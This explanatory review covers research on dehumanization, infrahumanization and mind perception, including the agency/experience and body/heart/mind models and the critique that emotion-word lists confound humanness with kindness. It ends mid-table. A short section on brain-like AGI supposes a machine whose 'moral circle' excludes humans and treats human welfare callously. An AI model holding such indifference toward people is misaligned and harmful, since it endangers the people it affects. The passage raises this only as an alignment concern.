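# Dehumanization, infrahumanization and mind perception: how others come to be regarded as lesser

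## What it means to regard someone as lesser

Dehumanization means perceiving or treating a person or group as less than fully human. Social psychologists have done nearly all the research on it, most of it since 2000, and philosophers came to the subject late. Infrahumanization is a mild and common variant in which people attribute emotions they consider uniquely human, such as remorse, less to an out-group (any group they don't count as their own) than to their in-group. Mind perception is a broader term for judging whether something has a mind and what that mind can do. Psychologists often divide the mind's capacities into agency (planning, thinking, remembering, self-control) and experience (feeling pain, hunger, fear or joy).

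### Four separate judgements

Looking down on someone can mean thinking them less capable, liking them less, regarding them as less human, or thinking they deserve less moral concern, so that their pain and unfair treatment count for less. People often make several of these judgements at once, and some of the field's longest-running disputes are about which of them a given study has measured.

People can see someone as much less capable without regarding them as a lesser human being, as they do with infants. A six-month-old can't talk, plan or control its impulses, and almost any adult would outperform it on almost any test. Its parents still adore it, and strangers would run into traffic to save it, in large part because it is helpless.

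In their review *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers often measure dehumanization by asking how far traits such as being rational or educated apply to someone. Children would score low, because people acquire those traits as they grow up. Yet adults simplify their speech so that a child can follow, which Vaes and colleagues take as a sign that they recognize the child's full humanness. The measure could therefore mistake a low estimate of someone's abilities for dehumanization. Vaes and colleagues extend this worry to people with intellectual impairments, who would also score low. But as Nick Haslam recounts in *Dehumanization* (2006), people have compared those with cognitive disabilities to parasites and denied them full humanity, partly on the grounds that they supposedly felt little pain. Since a low estimate of someone's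 abilities has accompanied devotion in one case and degradation in the other, something besides the estimate must determine which occurs.

The other judgements don't always go together either. Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as conspiring to rule the world, which implies that they are highly competent. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith (2025), in *Real Dehumanization*, uses this case to argue that people can think a group subhuman and still believe it has exceptional strength or even "preternatural intelligence". Vaes and colleagues cite findings that people dehumanize sexualized women, whom they don't dislike. People can also treat nonhuman animals very well, and the Hedgehog Review (2021), summarizing a critique of the field by the psychologist Harriet Over, gives the examples of dogs and pandas.

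Some of the better evidence that dislike and dehumanization are distinct comes from small children. Vaes and colleagues describe two studies by Zhou and Hare, who assigned 3- to 6-year-olds to "minimal groups", which have no history or real basis. The children used pictures to rate their own group and the other one. They also took tests of whether they understood that another person can believe something untrue, including a harder, second-order version about what one person thinks another believes. Children preferred their own group well before they could pass any of these tests. Only those with some grasp of other people's beliefs rated the out-group as less human, and the gap was larger among those who passed the second-order version. Children who pass such tests may also just be better at following an unfamiliar picture task, and Zhou and Hare's controls for age and gender don't fully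 rule that out. Still, if rating a group as less human were only a way of expressing dislike, the two should have appeared at the same age.

Moral concern can also fall away while the victim's humanity goes unquestioned. Albert Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, set out the ways in which people with ordinary consciences manage to do terrible things. Dehumanizing the victims is one of them. But people also call dead civilians "collateral damage", or tell themselves that the responsibility lies with whoever gave the order, or find a worse atrocity to compare their own with. A bomber crew can do all of this while believing that the people below are exactly as human as they are. Callous treatment, then, is weak evidence of dehumanization when it's the only evidence available. (Whether dehumanization causes violence in the first place is a matter of live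 dispute.)

### All-or-nothing and graded accounts

Researchers also disagree about what "less human" means. For Smith, to dehumanize people is to conceive of them as less-than-human creatures, "essentially having less intrinsic value than is accorded to human beings". In *Dehumanisation paves the way for the very worst things…*, an interview with Over (2021), Smith described it more simply as "regarding other people as subhuman creatures". On this account, people are seen as either human or subhuman, with no degrees in between.

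Smith explains this attitude by two tendencies. People automatically recognize other people as human, and they defer to experts, even against the evidence of their senses. Someone who learns from a physicist that a solid chair is mostly empty space will generally accept it. So when supposed authorities announce that some group isn't really human, many people accept that too. But they still automatically perceive the group's members as human. The dehumanizer therefore sees the same person as both wholly human and wholly subhuman, and finds this contradiction disturbing in a way that an animal isn't. Smith compares this to the horror people feel at a werewolf but not at an ordinary wolf. Smith accepts the odd consequence that people who seem to regard others as nothing more than animals probably aren't dehumanizing them.

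Vaes and colleagues class Smith's work as "categorical", meaning that people either grant others a human essence or deny it to them. The label fits because Smith's account doesn't allow for degrees, but it is a little misleading because Smith thinks the denial never completely succeeds.

Most psychologists treat dehumanization as a matter of degree. In *The emotional side of prejudice* (2000), the paper that launched research on infrahumanization, Jacques-Philippe Leyens, Paladino and colleagues proposed that people associate "secondary" emotions, the ones they consider typically human, more with their own group than with others. Haslam distinguished two senses of humanness, so that people can liken others to animals or to machines, and can do either partially. On this view, a dehumanized person is seen as having some human characteristics but lacking others, and as less human than, say,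 another group or the same person in a different setting. No one has to believe that the person is literally an animal or a machine. The distinction from Smith's view isn't entirely clear, because Leyens's group interpreted their results as the denial of a "human essence" to out-groups. That sounds all-or-nothing, although they measured a difference in how readily people assigned certain emotions.

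Both camps have to address what the literature calls the paradox of dehumanization. An observer has to register a target as human before denying its humanity, so the denial seems to presuppose what it denies. This is barely a problem for the graded view, since people can withhold some human qualities while still granting others. Vaes and colleagues add a sequence in which an observer first detects that a mind is present and only then decides how much to credit it with. Smith accepts the contradiction and builds the theory on it.

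The choice between the two accounts depends mostly on which cases a definition has to cover. Smith objects that the psychologists' definitions don't fit the paradigm cases. The clearest example is Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske's prediction that people would dehumanize only groups they saw as both hostile and incompetent, such as addicts and the homeless. The Nazis dehumanized Jews but portrayed them as brilliant conspirators. The objection is weaker against Haslam, because his list of human qualities that can be denied to people includes warmth and moral sensibility, and a brilliant conspirator can lack both. Haslam also wants the concept to extend well beyond atrocity, for example to a medical system that treats patients as passive objects, and Smith's definition excludes many such cases.

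The two sides are probably studying partly different things. A small gap in how much remorse students attribute to foreigners may have little to do with what the members of a lynch mob were thinking, and anyone who argues from one to the other needs a separate reason to connect them. Smith similarly complains that broad definitions group "empirically disunified phenomena under a single semantic umbrella".

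Dehumanization can also be blatant or subtle, depending on how openly people do it. Someone who tells a researcher that a certain group is less evolved is dehumanizing it blatantly. Someone who would be appalled by that statement is still dehumanizing the group subtly, perhaps without knowing it, if they credit it with a little less nostalgia or guilt. Blatant dehumanization can be a matter of degree, since people can openly rate a group as somewhat less human, as they can on one of the most popular scales. Kteily and Bruneau (2017), in *Darker Demons of Our Nature*, reviewed research across contexts and concluded that the blatant form is surprisingly common. They also found that it helps predict aggressive attitudes and behavior beyond what subtle dehumanization and dislike predict.

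### From natural slaves to the laboratory

The idea that some people are lesser is far older than the research on it. In the fourth century BC Aristotle described "natural slaves", foreigners who supposedly lacked the full capacity to reason, therefore couldn't govern themselves, and so could be enslaved for their own good. His argument moves from a claim about ability to a claim about how one may treat people, with little to justify the step. Modern psychological work began as a response to mass violence. In a 1976 essay on massacres that authorities had sanctioned, summarized by Haslam, Herbert Kelman argued that the usual restraints on killing weaken when perpetrators deny their victims "identity", the standing of a distinct individual who makes choices, and "community", a place in a network of people who care for each other. In 1975 Bandura and two colleagues had published an experiment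 in which participants treated people especially harshly if those people had been described as lacking human qualities. Psychologists wrote about the subject only occasionally for the next quarter of a century. Leyens's group then moved it from war to the laboratory, with evidence that people deny secondary emotions to out-groups they have no conflict with. Haslam's 2006 review went further and called dehumanization an everyday social phenomenon. Kteily and Bruneau were partly reacting to this shift. They thought a field that had begun with open denials of humanity in war and genocide was spending too much of its time on subtle ones.

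### How researchers measure it

Fifty years of work have produced four main families of measurement.

- **Trait and emotion ratings.** Participants say how far various characteristically human traits or emotions apply to a group, and researchers read lower ratings as dehumanization.
- **Animal or machine imagery.** Participants associate groups with animals or machines, or place them somewhere along the familiar "Ascent of Man" picture, which runs from an ape on all fours to an upright modern human.
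- **Face-perception tasks.** Participants press a key when a doll's or animal's face, slowly morphing into a person's, starts to look human, or they try to recognize upside-down pictures, which is normally much harder with people than with objects.
- **Brain recordings.** Researchers check whether the brain activity that people normally evoke is weaker for some groups, or whether it separates members of those groups less sharply from dolls.

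Scores from the first two families often correlate highly, which Vaes and colleagues take as a sign that they measure similar concepts. That inference is reasonable, but both families depend on what the words and pictures mean to participants. A rating of "rational" reflects capability as well as humanness, as the example of the infant shows, and a rating of "warm" could easily reflect liking.

The face and brain methods mostly avoid this problem but require a longer chain of inference. In four studies that Vaes and colleagues review, participants sorted faces into humans and avatars while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Most of the faces were human, with an occasional doll-like face made by blending about 30% of a human face with 70% of a doll's. An early signal, about 170 milliseconds after a face appeared, differed between human and doll-like faces whichever group the faces belonged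 to. A later signal, which peaks between 250 and 500 milliseconds and is larger the more deviant a stimulus seems, generally differed less between the two when the faces came from an out-group. Vaes and colleagues interpret the first signal as a sign of detecting a mind and the second as a sign of deciding how much mind to attribute.

The results fit that account, and the later signal correlated with a behavioral measure of attributing minds. But people are also worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own and may process them less thoroughly, which could also explain the results. The early signal didn't vary with group, which counts somewhat against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

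None of the four families measures moral concern, so researchers have to measure it separately, for example through support for violence or willingness to help, and then test whether humanness scores predict it. Vaes and colleagues cite studies in which the scores predict moral concern beyond what dislike predicts.

### The same question about a machine

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose learning and motivation use algorithms similar to the human brain's. Its designers would write its reward function, the part of the program that would mark outcomes as good or bad and play the role that innate drives such as hunger and sympathy play in people.

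Steven Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, explores giving such a machine something like the instincts behind human compassion. But people have those instincts and still dehumanize each other. Byrnes warns that the plan could fail if the machine has the wrong "moral circle", in which case it might be as callous about human welfare as most humans are about the welfare of bacteria. The machine's abilities could also differ from a person's. Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* gives the example of a machine with ten times more virtual neurons than a human brain could hold.

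If a machine had human social instincts but was far faster and more capable than people, it would be correct to judge humans less capable. Nobody knows whether it would go on to make the other judgements involved in regarding someone as lesser, as Aristotle did, or would regard people more as adults regard an infant. It presumably wouldn't judge people by their humanness. The closest equivalent would be whether its social instincts responded to humans at all.

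## How people judge what kind of mind another has

Most people think that adults, infants and dogs all have minds, but of different kinds. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) concluded that people judge agency and experience separately. They were testing researchers' long-held assumption that people rank minds on a single scale, from less to more. Most later work uses the terms "agency" and "experience" as they did.

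### A map of minds

Gray and colleagues collected 2,399 completed online surveys from 2,040 people. Every survey covered the same 13 characters: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the respondent, a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot called Kismet. Eighteen versions of the survey each asked about a single capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain or to plan. Respondents saw all 78 possible pairs of characters and marked on a five-point scale which of the two had more of that capacity. Six other versions each asked for a personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more.

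Gray and colleagues averaged the answers to give each character a score on each capacity. They then used factor analysis, which groups scores that rise and fall together into a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variance. Eleven capacities went mainly with the first, experience: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other seven went mainly with agency: self-control, morality, memory, recognizing emotions, planning, communication and thought. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance and agency for 8%.

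The 88% probably reflects how far the characters differ in having more or less mind overall, so those percentages don't mean that experience matters eleven times as much as agency. A factor analysis of this kind first finds the dimension that explains the most variation, then the one that explains most of what remains. It then rotates the two so that each capacity lies close to one or the other, which spreads the variance more evenly. The 88% equals the first dimension's score before rotation (15.85) divided by the 18 capacities. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) repeated the survey with 248 people and calculated the shares after rotation, which were 42% for agency and 39% for experience.

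Respondents rated ordinary adults, including themselves, highest in both experience and agency, and saw the dead woman as having neither. Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) describes the infant as high in experience and low in agency, and God as the opposite. Respondents rated the fetus and the man in a vegetative state low in agency and middling in experience, perhaps because they disagreed about whether either could feel anything. They rated Kismet middling in agency and very low in experience.

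Respondents tended to like characters with more agency or more experience, to want to save them from destruction, and to think they had souls. But when one survey asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death, the answers correlated strongly with agency (r = 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and weakly with experience (0.22). Another survey asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and the answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues connect these results to an old distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong.

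In 1879 a Native American named Standing Bear sued the US government to be recognized as a person. His case shows what is at stake in being a moral patient. Waytz, Gray and colleagues recount in *Causes and consequences of mind perception* that he told the court his hand was a different color from theirs, "but if I pierce it, I shall feel pain". These words appeal to experience and don't mention reason or self-control.

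The correlations are striking, but they are based on only 13 characters, some of them very unusual. They show that people who compare a robot with an infant care about the infant's feelings. The survey couldn't have detected whether a slightly lower estimate of a foreigner's feelings makes people more willing to hurt that foreigner.

### What the map leaves out

Weisman and colleagues identified a more basic limitation of the method. Each respondent considered only one capacity, so nobody judged whether any two capacities belong together. If one group of people ranked animals by weight and another ranked them by lifespan, the two rankings would look rather alike, but that wouldn't show that people think of weight and lifespan as the same sort of thing. Similarly, matching rankings for joy and pain don't show that people regard the two as closely related.

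Weisman and colleagues therefore had each participant rate a single entity on 40 capacities, from 0 (not at all capable) to 6 (highly capable). The first two studies, with about 400 Americans each, used a beetle or a robot because people disagree about what those can do. If participants who think a beetle feels pain also tend to think it gets hungry, then people probably see the two capacities as related. A third study showed participants the beetle and the robot side by side, and a fourth used 21 entities ranging from a stapler to an adult human.

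All four studies produced the same three clusters, which Weisman and colleagues called body, heart and mind:

- **Body** includes hunger, pain, tiredness and fear. It also includes free will, possibly because ordinary people use that phrase for the ability to move of one's own accord.
- **Heart** includes embarrassment, pride and guilt, along with telling right from wrong and exercising self-restraint.
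- **Mind** includes seeing, hearing, remembering, communicating and working toward a goal.

Each cluster mixes agency with experience. For example, participants who thought an entity could feel guilt, an experience, also tended to think it could restrain itself, a form of agency.

The longer list of capacities might have caused the difference, so Weisman and colleagues repeated the original pairwise comparisons with all 40 capacities and 549 people. Two dimensions close to agency and experience appeared again. This is good evidence that the number of dimensions depends on the task. People seem to use something like agency and experience when they compare beings, and something like body, heart and mind when they consider what a single being can do. The three-part division captures judgments that the two-dimensional map misses. Participants readily agreed that robots could see and sense temperature,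 which are forms of experience, but denied that they had free will or knew right from wrong.

Newer studies haven't settled how many dimensions mind perception has. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, noted that several of the original 18 capacities, such as personality and consciousness, fit both dimensions about equally well. Malle's own studies used longer lists of capacities and found three dimensions, in effect splitting agency into one dimension for moral and mental self-regulation and another for perceiving, remembering and communicating. McMurtrie (2023) found two dimensions in the ratings of 181 people. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had every participant rate 40 or more entities on every capacity, and a single dimension explained about 80 to 85% of the variance in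 each of four studies.

The single dimension is less of a challenge than it looks. Tzelios and colleagues used only 11 capacities, and their entities included a rock and a chair. With entities like those, the largest difference is bound to be whether something has a mind at all, which probably also explains the 88% in the original survey. A single scale also loses a lot of information. The dog ranked near the top, above the chimpanzee and just below the elderly. God, who was high in agency on the original map, ranked below a cockroach. A person with a drug addiction ranked below an infant and a cat, but we can't tell from that ranking whether participants doubted the person's self-control or their capacity to suffer.

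Weisman, Legare and colleagues questioned 711 adults and 693 children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu for *Similarities and differences in concepts of mental life among adults and children*. In every country, among both adults and children, beliefs about thinking were distinct from beliefs about bodily sensation. Agency and experience are a useful shorthand for that split, but emotions and moral capacities don't fit neatly on either side.

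### What prompts people to see a mind

People also have to suspect that something has a mind before they wonder what kind it has. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three reasons people see humanlike minds in pets, gods and machines. People know human minds best, so they attribute similar minds to things that resemble humans. They also look for intentions when they need to predict or control what something will do, and for minds when they want company.

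Waytz and colleagues review evidence that similarity, lack of control and loneliness all lead people to ascribe more mind to others. People ascribe more mind to nonhuman things that look human. They also ascribe more rationality to people who share their politics, and judge political opponents less capable of "logical analysis". A car that lurches forward during braking can seem to have a will of its own, while one that responds perfectly to its driver seems like a mere machine. In one experiment, people who had been unable to control a set of moving marbles attributed more intention to them. Lonely people ascribe more mental states to pets and machines and believe more strongly in God, and the same happens when experimenters make people feel lonely.

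Much of this evidence concerns nonhuman things, which most people assume are mindless until something suggests otherwise, whereas they start by assuming that other people have minds. Still, the theory offers a simple explanation for indifference to strangers. People have little reason to think about a stranger's mind if they see little resemblance between themselves and the stranger, don't need to predict the stranger's behavior and already have enough friends.

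Enemies may be a special case. Waytz and colleagues cite findings that people see more intention behind bad outcomes than good ones, and more behind unpredictable behavior than predictable behavior. A hostile group should therefore seem calculating, even if unfamiliarity makes its members' feelings easy to overlook. That would fit propaganda that portrayed Jews as brilliant conspirators, though these experiments didn't test anything so extreme.

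### Why other minds seem dimmer

Even when people recognize that someone else has a mind, they tend to see it as a weaker version of their own. Waytz, Juliana Schroeder and Epley named this tendency the "lesser minds problem" in 2013. Schroeder's *The Ordinary and Extraordinary Struggle of Social Life* divides it into three parts. Other minds seem less intense, so observers underestimate how much physical pain or social rejection hurts other people. Other minds also seem less effective, in that people expect their own future behavior to follow their intentions but other people's to follow circumstances. Finally, other minds seem less objective, since people think they are better than others at avoiding bias.

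Schroeder's explanation is that people experience their own minds directly but have to infer everyone else's from behavior, stereotypes and their own reactions. This takes effort, and people often don't make enough. In an experiment by Epley, Carey Morewedge and Boaz Keysar, a participant moved objects between boxes as instructed by a "director", who couldn't see into some of the boxes. When the director asked for the smallest truck, the participant could see one smaller than any the director could see. Participants should have ignored it, but 51% of children and 21% of adults reached for it. Other studies found that adults made this mistake more often when they had something else to think about.

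Schroeder also points out that people become more empathetic when experimenters tell them to imagine another person's feelings, and argues that such instructions would have no effect if people did this automatically. That doesn't quite follow, because people might consider other minds a little automatically and more when asked. The truck experiment is better evidence, since participants acted on their own view even though they had good reason to use someone else's.

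Schroeder seems to go too far in calling the tendency to see other minds as lesser "the essence of dehumanization". The tendency applies to everyone except oneself, including friends and family, so it can't explain why people dehumanize some groups and not others. Being biased isn't an inhuman trait, either. The gap also doesn't show up in broad ratings of what people are capable of. The original survey's respondents put other ordinary adults at the top of the map alongside themselves, and participants in one of Tzelios and colleagues' studies placed "you" just below "human adult". People apparently grant that others have the same capacities as they do, but underestimate how strongly someone else feels something at a particular moment.

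### Detecting a mind, then crediting it

In the two-phase model of Vaes and colleagues, an observer first either detects a mind or doesn't. A few signs of life can be enough to start mentalizing, that is, inferring thoughts, feelings and intentions, but a floor tile or a coffee cup doesn't trigger it. In the second phase, where the model places dehumanization, the observer credits the detected mind with more or less capacity, using both what they see and what they already know or want. For example, turning a face upside down lowers the estimate, and emphasizing its eyes raises it. Belonging to an out-group also generally lowers it.

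The main support comes from four brain-recording studies of how sharply people distinguish human faces from doll-like ones. The group a face belonged to generally affected the later brain signal, the P300, but not the earlier one, the N170.

The N170 result is weak evidence for a phase that detects minds. Researchers already knew that this signal responds more to human faces than to objects, animal faces or other body parts, and the doll-like faces were visibly less human. The signal may respond only to whether something looks like a human face. A better test would use faces that look equally human but differ in whether the observer believes a mind is behind them.

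The P300 bears more directly on how much mind people attribute to others, particularly since it correlated with a behavioral measure of that attribution. In an earlier study by the same group, which used pictures of scantily dressed people, the P300 differed less between women and matching dolls than between men and theirs. This gender difference was absent when the people weren't sexualized. Unfamiliarity with the faces of another ethnic group can't explain that result. But a smaller P300 difference shows only that the observer's brain treated the person and the doll more alike. The person could have seemed more like a doll, the doll could have seemed more like a person, or the observer could have been paying less attention.

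In one of the four studies, the P300 didn't vary with group but was weaker for upside-down faces. Vaes and colleagues suggest that participants noticed a face's orientation more than a group label that appeared only at the start of each block. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. If it is right, the group effect depends on what catches people's attention.

The model also implies that people can't deny others a mind until they understand what it is to have one. Zhou and Hare (2026), in *The Emergence of Belief Attribution and Dehumanization Are Associated*, tested this idea with preschoolers in China. The first experiment had 117 children aged three to six, and the second had 130 aged three and four. Each child picked one of two supposedly competing teams, green or yellow. In one of the false-belief tests, Fangfang puts a ball in a basket and leaves,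 and Lili moves it to a box. Children pass if they say Fangfang will look in the basket.

To rate each team, the children used a four-step scale of pictures that looked steadily more human, scored from 0 to 3. These were the average ratings:

| Children | Own team | Other team |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: passed a false-belief question (94) | 2.54 | 1.29 |
| Experiment 1: passed none (23) | 2.35 | 2.17 |
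| Experiment 2: passed a false-belief question (89) | 2.54 | 1.73 |
| Experiment 2: passed none (41) | 2.05 | 2.46 |

The gap was reliable only among the children who passed. Zhou and Hare found this in two experiments, the second of them preregistered, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. The evidence for a wider gap among children who passed the second-order test is weaker. It comes from 51 children in the first experiment, and the second experiment had only 15 such children and found no reliable difference.

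In the second experiment, children who understood false beliefs also liked the other team less than the remaining children did, which slightly complicates Vaes and colleagues' description of the pattern as unique to dehumanization. The early preference for one's own team appears in both experiments. Children who failed every belief question expressed this preference on a picture scale, so they could evidently use one. Zhou and Hare controlled for verbal ability in the first experiment, but they didn't measure executive function, the ability to direct attention and control impulses, and concede that it could explain both results.

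Zhou and Hare found some sign of a link between dehumanization and harm. Children chose how spicy the other team's burgers would be, after hearing that spicy ones would hurt the team's tummies and make them cry. Among the 51 most advanced children in the first experiment, those who rated the other team as less human chose spicier burgers. The link became only marginally significant once the researchers accounted for how much the children liked each team.

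These experiments support the two-phase model only indirectly. By their first birthday, infants recognize that other people see and intend things, so even the children who failed the belief tests had long been able to detect minds. The experiments link dehumanization to a fairly advanced understanding of minds, but they don't show that one phase precedes the other. They fit poorly with the common idea that people dehumanize others because they are bad at understanding minds, since the children who understood minds better rated the other team as less human.

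## Denying out-groups the emotions thought to be uniquely human

Zhou and Hare had children choose pictures to show how human another team was. Studies of adults have usually been less direct. To study infrahumanization, Leyens and colleagues asked people which emotions various groups feel and inferred from the answers how human the respondents thought those groups were. That inference is now in serious doubt, because in most of these studies the supposedly uniquely human emotions were also the nicer ones.

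### Emotions as a sign of humanness

Infrahumanization theory builds on psychological essentialism, the idea that people treat members of a category as sharing a hidden nature that makes them what they are. People think this way about species, and often about nations and ethnic groups. Leyens and his colleagues predicted that people would see their own group as having more of the human essence than other groups, mostly without realizing it.

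In *Emotional prejudice can lead to infra-humanisation*, Demoulin, Rodríguez Torres and colleagues (2004) describe how they asked students in Belgium and Tenerife to list the features that best define human nature, to find out what people think the human essence is. Both groups most often named intelligence, followed by *sentiment* (*sentimiento* in Spanish) and then language. French speakers use *sentiment* for emotions that they think only humans have, and *émotion* for those they think animals share. The students rarely mentioned *émotion*.

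Demoulin and colleagues argue that people see each of the three features as necessary for being human, so denying a group just one of them makes the group seem less human. This claim goes somewhat beyond what the lists show, since people can think a feature is typical of humans without thinking it is necessary.

The researchers studied emotions partly because any group can claim them. A poor, badly educated group may struggle to believe it is more intelligent than a richer one, but it can easily believe it feels more deeply. People are also less likely to censor themselves about emotions than about intelligence.

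Participants in Belgium, Spain and the United States considered tenderness, love, hope, guilt and shame uniquely human. These are called "secondary" emotions. Participants thought that animals share "primary" emotions such as surprise, anger, pain, pleasure and fear. They also thought that secondary emotions are less intense and harder to see, appear later in life, and have more to do with morality and thinking. There was no sharp boundary between the two kinds, and researchers haven't always drawn it in the same place, with some counting happiness as primary and others as secondary.

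### The first experiments

In 2001, Leyens's group published one of the first experiments, which compared Canary Islanders with mainland Spaniards. The islanders had lower status, and relations between the two groups were mildly tense. Participants received a list of 26 words that included pleasant and unpleasant emotions of both kinds, the words "intelligence" and "talent", and some unrelated traits. Half of them picked about a dozen words as typical of their own group, and the other half did the same for the other group.

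Both islanders and mainlanders divided primary emotions about evenly but chose more secondary emotions, the ones thought to be uniquely human, for their own group. The islanders did so even though they rated the two groups as equally intelligent, whereas the higher-status mainlanders rated themselves as much more intelligent.

Later experiments used less obvious methods. In one, Belgians sorted names and emotion words by pressing two keys. They responded faster when Belgian names shared a key with secondary emotions and North African names shared one with primary emotions (826 milliseconds on average) than when the pairings were reversed (883 milliseconds). Similar effects also appeared between groups that weren't in conflict. Demoulin and colleagues found that French-speaking Belgians associated secondary emotions more with themselves than with the French, and that Americans associated them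 more with themselves than with Mexicans.

Two experiments suggest that simple familiarity doesn't explain why people attribute more secondary emotions to their own group than to out-groups, though it may explain the "lesser minds" problem. Secondary emotions are hard to see from outside, so if familiarity were the explanation, people should attribute the most to themselves, whom they know best. When Leyens's group tested this with Canary Islanders, participants attributed more of these emotions to islanders in general than to themselves, and the fewest to mainlanders. A second experiment found no difference between the self and the in-group.

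### Why unpleasant emotions mattered

Participants generally assigned more secondary emotions to their own group than to the out-group, even when the emotions were unpleasant to feel, such as guilt, remorse and melancholy. Ordinary favoritism should lead people to assign unpleasant emotions to the out-group. Leyens's group included these emotions to address a more obvious explanation for the effect, that people just say nicer things about their own group. They wrote in 2001 that if the effect were merely a bias toward positive emotions, it "would lose its interest and originality". From the results, they concluded that participants must be claiming humanness for their group rather than goodness.

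The argument is clever, but it works only if an emotion that feels bad also reflects badly on the person who has it. In *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, Enock, Tipper and Over (2021) pointed out that this isn't always so. Remorse is miserable to feel, but most people would rather deal with a wrongdoer who feels it than one who doesn't. Schadenfreude, pleasure at someone else's misfortune, feels good but reflects badly on the person who feels it. The earlier researchers had balanced their lists for how emotions feel ("valence") but not for how kind they make someone seem ("prosociality").

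The word list from the Canary Islands experiment shows the problem. In English translation, its unpleasant secondary emotions were melancholia, resignation and disarray, and its unpleasant primary emotions were aversion, anger and irritation. An angry or irritated person may well be a threat, unlike a melancholy one. A Canary Islander who assigned the secondary emotions to islanders and the primary ones to mainlanders could therefore have been thinking only about who was nicer.

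### How kinder words could produce the effect

Suppose, for example, that people think their own group feels kind emotions at a strength of 5 and unkind emotions at 3, while the out-group feels both at 4. Suppose also that they don't care which emotions are uniquely human.

Suppose people rate their in-group 5 on kind emotions and 3 on the rest, and rate the out-group 4 on both. A researcher gives them a list of secondary emotions, 80% of which are kind, and a list of primary emotions, 40% of which are kind. On the secondary list, the in-group averages 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6, which is 0.6 above the out-group's 4. On the primary list, the in-group averages 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8, which is 0.2 below the out-group. The researcher would report that people reserve the uniquely human emotions for their in-group, although humanness did not affect the ratings.

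With these ratings, the in-group's lead on a list is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of words on the list that are kind. If exactly half the words on the primary list are kind, the lead is zero. Pairing that list with a mostly kind secondary list would produce the classic result, in which the in-group leads on secondary emotions and the groups tie on primary ones.

### Testing kindness against humanness

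Enock and her co-authors tested the two explanations in 13 experiments with 130 people each. The first six used both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Christians rated Christians and Muslims, and other participants compared people like themselves with criminals, child molesters, opponents of vaccination, people who ignored Covid distancing rules or climate change deniers. The old effect partly reappeared. Participants thought four of the six out-groups felt less of both the pleasant and the unpleasant human emotions, but they also thought those groups felt less of some emotions that animals share.

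The next six experiments used the same groups but added unkind emotions, some thought to be uniquely human (arrogance, schadenfreude, contempt and scorn) and some shared with animals (hostility, irritation, anger and disgust). Participants attributed more arrogance and scorn to every out-group than to the in-group, whereas they should have attributed less if people deny out-groups human emotions as such. They also attributed fewer kind emotions to every out-group, whether or not animals share them. The only exception was that participants thought climate change deniers and believers felt about equally angry, hostile, irritated and disgusted, perhaps because they could easily imagine believers being angry.

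Most of these out-groups had reputations that might have hidden subtler effects. People would expect child molesters to be unkind, for example. So in the last experiment, participants estimated numbers of dots and learned that they were "spatial-estimators" or "object-estimators", groups that meant nothing to them. They still attributed more kind emotions to their own group and more unkind ones to the other, and the humanness of the emotions did not reliably affect this favoritism.

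The same objection applies to research on helping. In an earlier study, people who attributed fewer secondary emotions to Hurricane Katrina victims of another race were less willing to help them. In *Reduced helping intentions are better explained by the attribution of antisocial emotions*, Enock and Over (2022) found that willingness to help rose when people attributed kind emotions to others and fell when they attributed unkind ones, whether or not the emotions were uniquely human.

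### How common the problem is

To find out how much of the older research had the same flaw, Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025) collected the word lists from 152 studies in 84 papers for *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* They then had 600 people rate 250 emotion terms. One group of 200 judged how uniquely human each emotion was, another how pleasant it was, and a third how kind someone who regularly felt it would be. Remorse scored 38 out of 100 for pleasantness, but someone who regularly felt it scored 61 for kindness.

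In 151 of the 152 studies, people considered the secondary emotions more human than the primary ones. But in 79.6% of the 152, the secondary emotions were also kinder, at least among either the pleasant words or the unpleasant ones. Among the 22 studies in the ten most cited papers, the figure was 95.5% (21 studies).

The 79.6% includes some mild cases. Bunce and colleagues counted a study even if only its unpleasant words differed in the expected direction. With 200 raters, even a small difference can be statistically significant. On average, the lists differed much less in kindness (0.65 standard deviations) than in humanness (1.58). The ratings also came from English speakers, while many of the original participants read the words in Spanish, French or Italian. Still, a modest difference in kindness could produce the modest effects these studies usually report.

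Researchers could have avoided the problem. Across all 250 terms, the more uniquely human emotions were very slightly less kind (r = −0.13), since people regard wickedness and pessimism as human too. That correlation depends on the choice of words, and Bunce and colleagues had deliberately added some unkind ones, but it does show that researchers had plenty of unkind human emotions to choose from.

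In another 16.4% of the studies, the primary emotions were more positive than the secondary ones. Favoritism should have worked against infrahumanization in those studies, so any that still found it would be good evidence for the theory. Bunce and colleagues didn't analyze the studies' original results and left that to future research.

### One experiment with two word lists

Finally, Bunce and colleagues ran their own experiment with 140 right-wing Christians in the UK. Participants rated Christians and Muslims using two of the lists, the one where secondary and primary emotions differed most in kindness and the one where they differed least. Scores run from 0 to 100.

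| Emotions | Kindness of the words | Rating of Christians | Rating of Muslims | Christians' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confounded list, secondary | 67.7 | 70.2 | 60.6 | 9.6 |
| Most confounded list, primary | 48.9 | 63.9 | 63.2 | 0.7 |
| Least confounded list, secondary | 59.4 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 4.6 |
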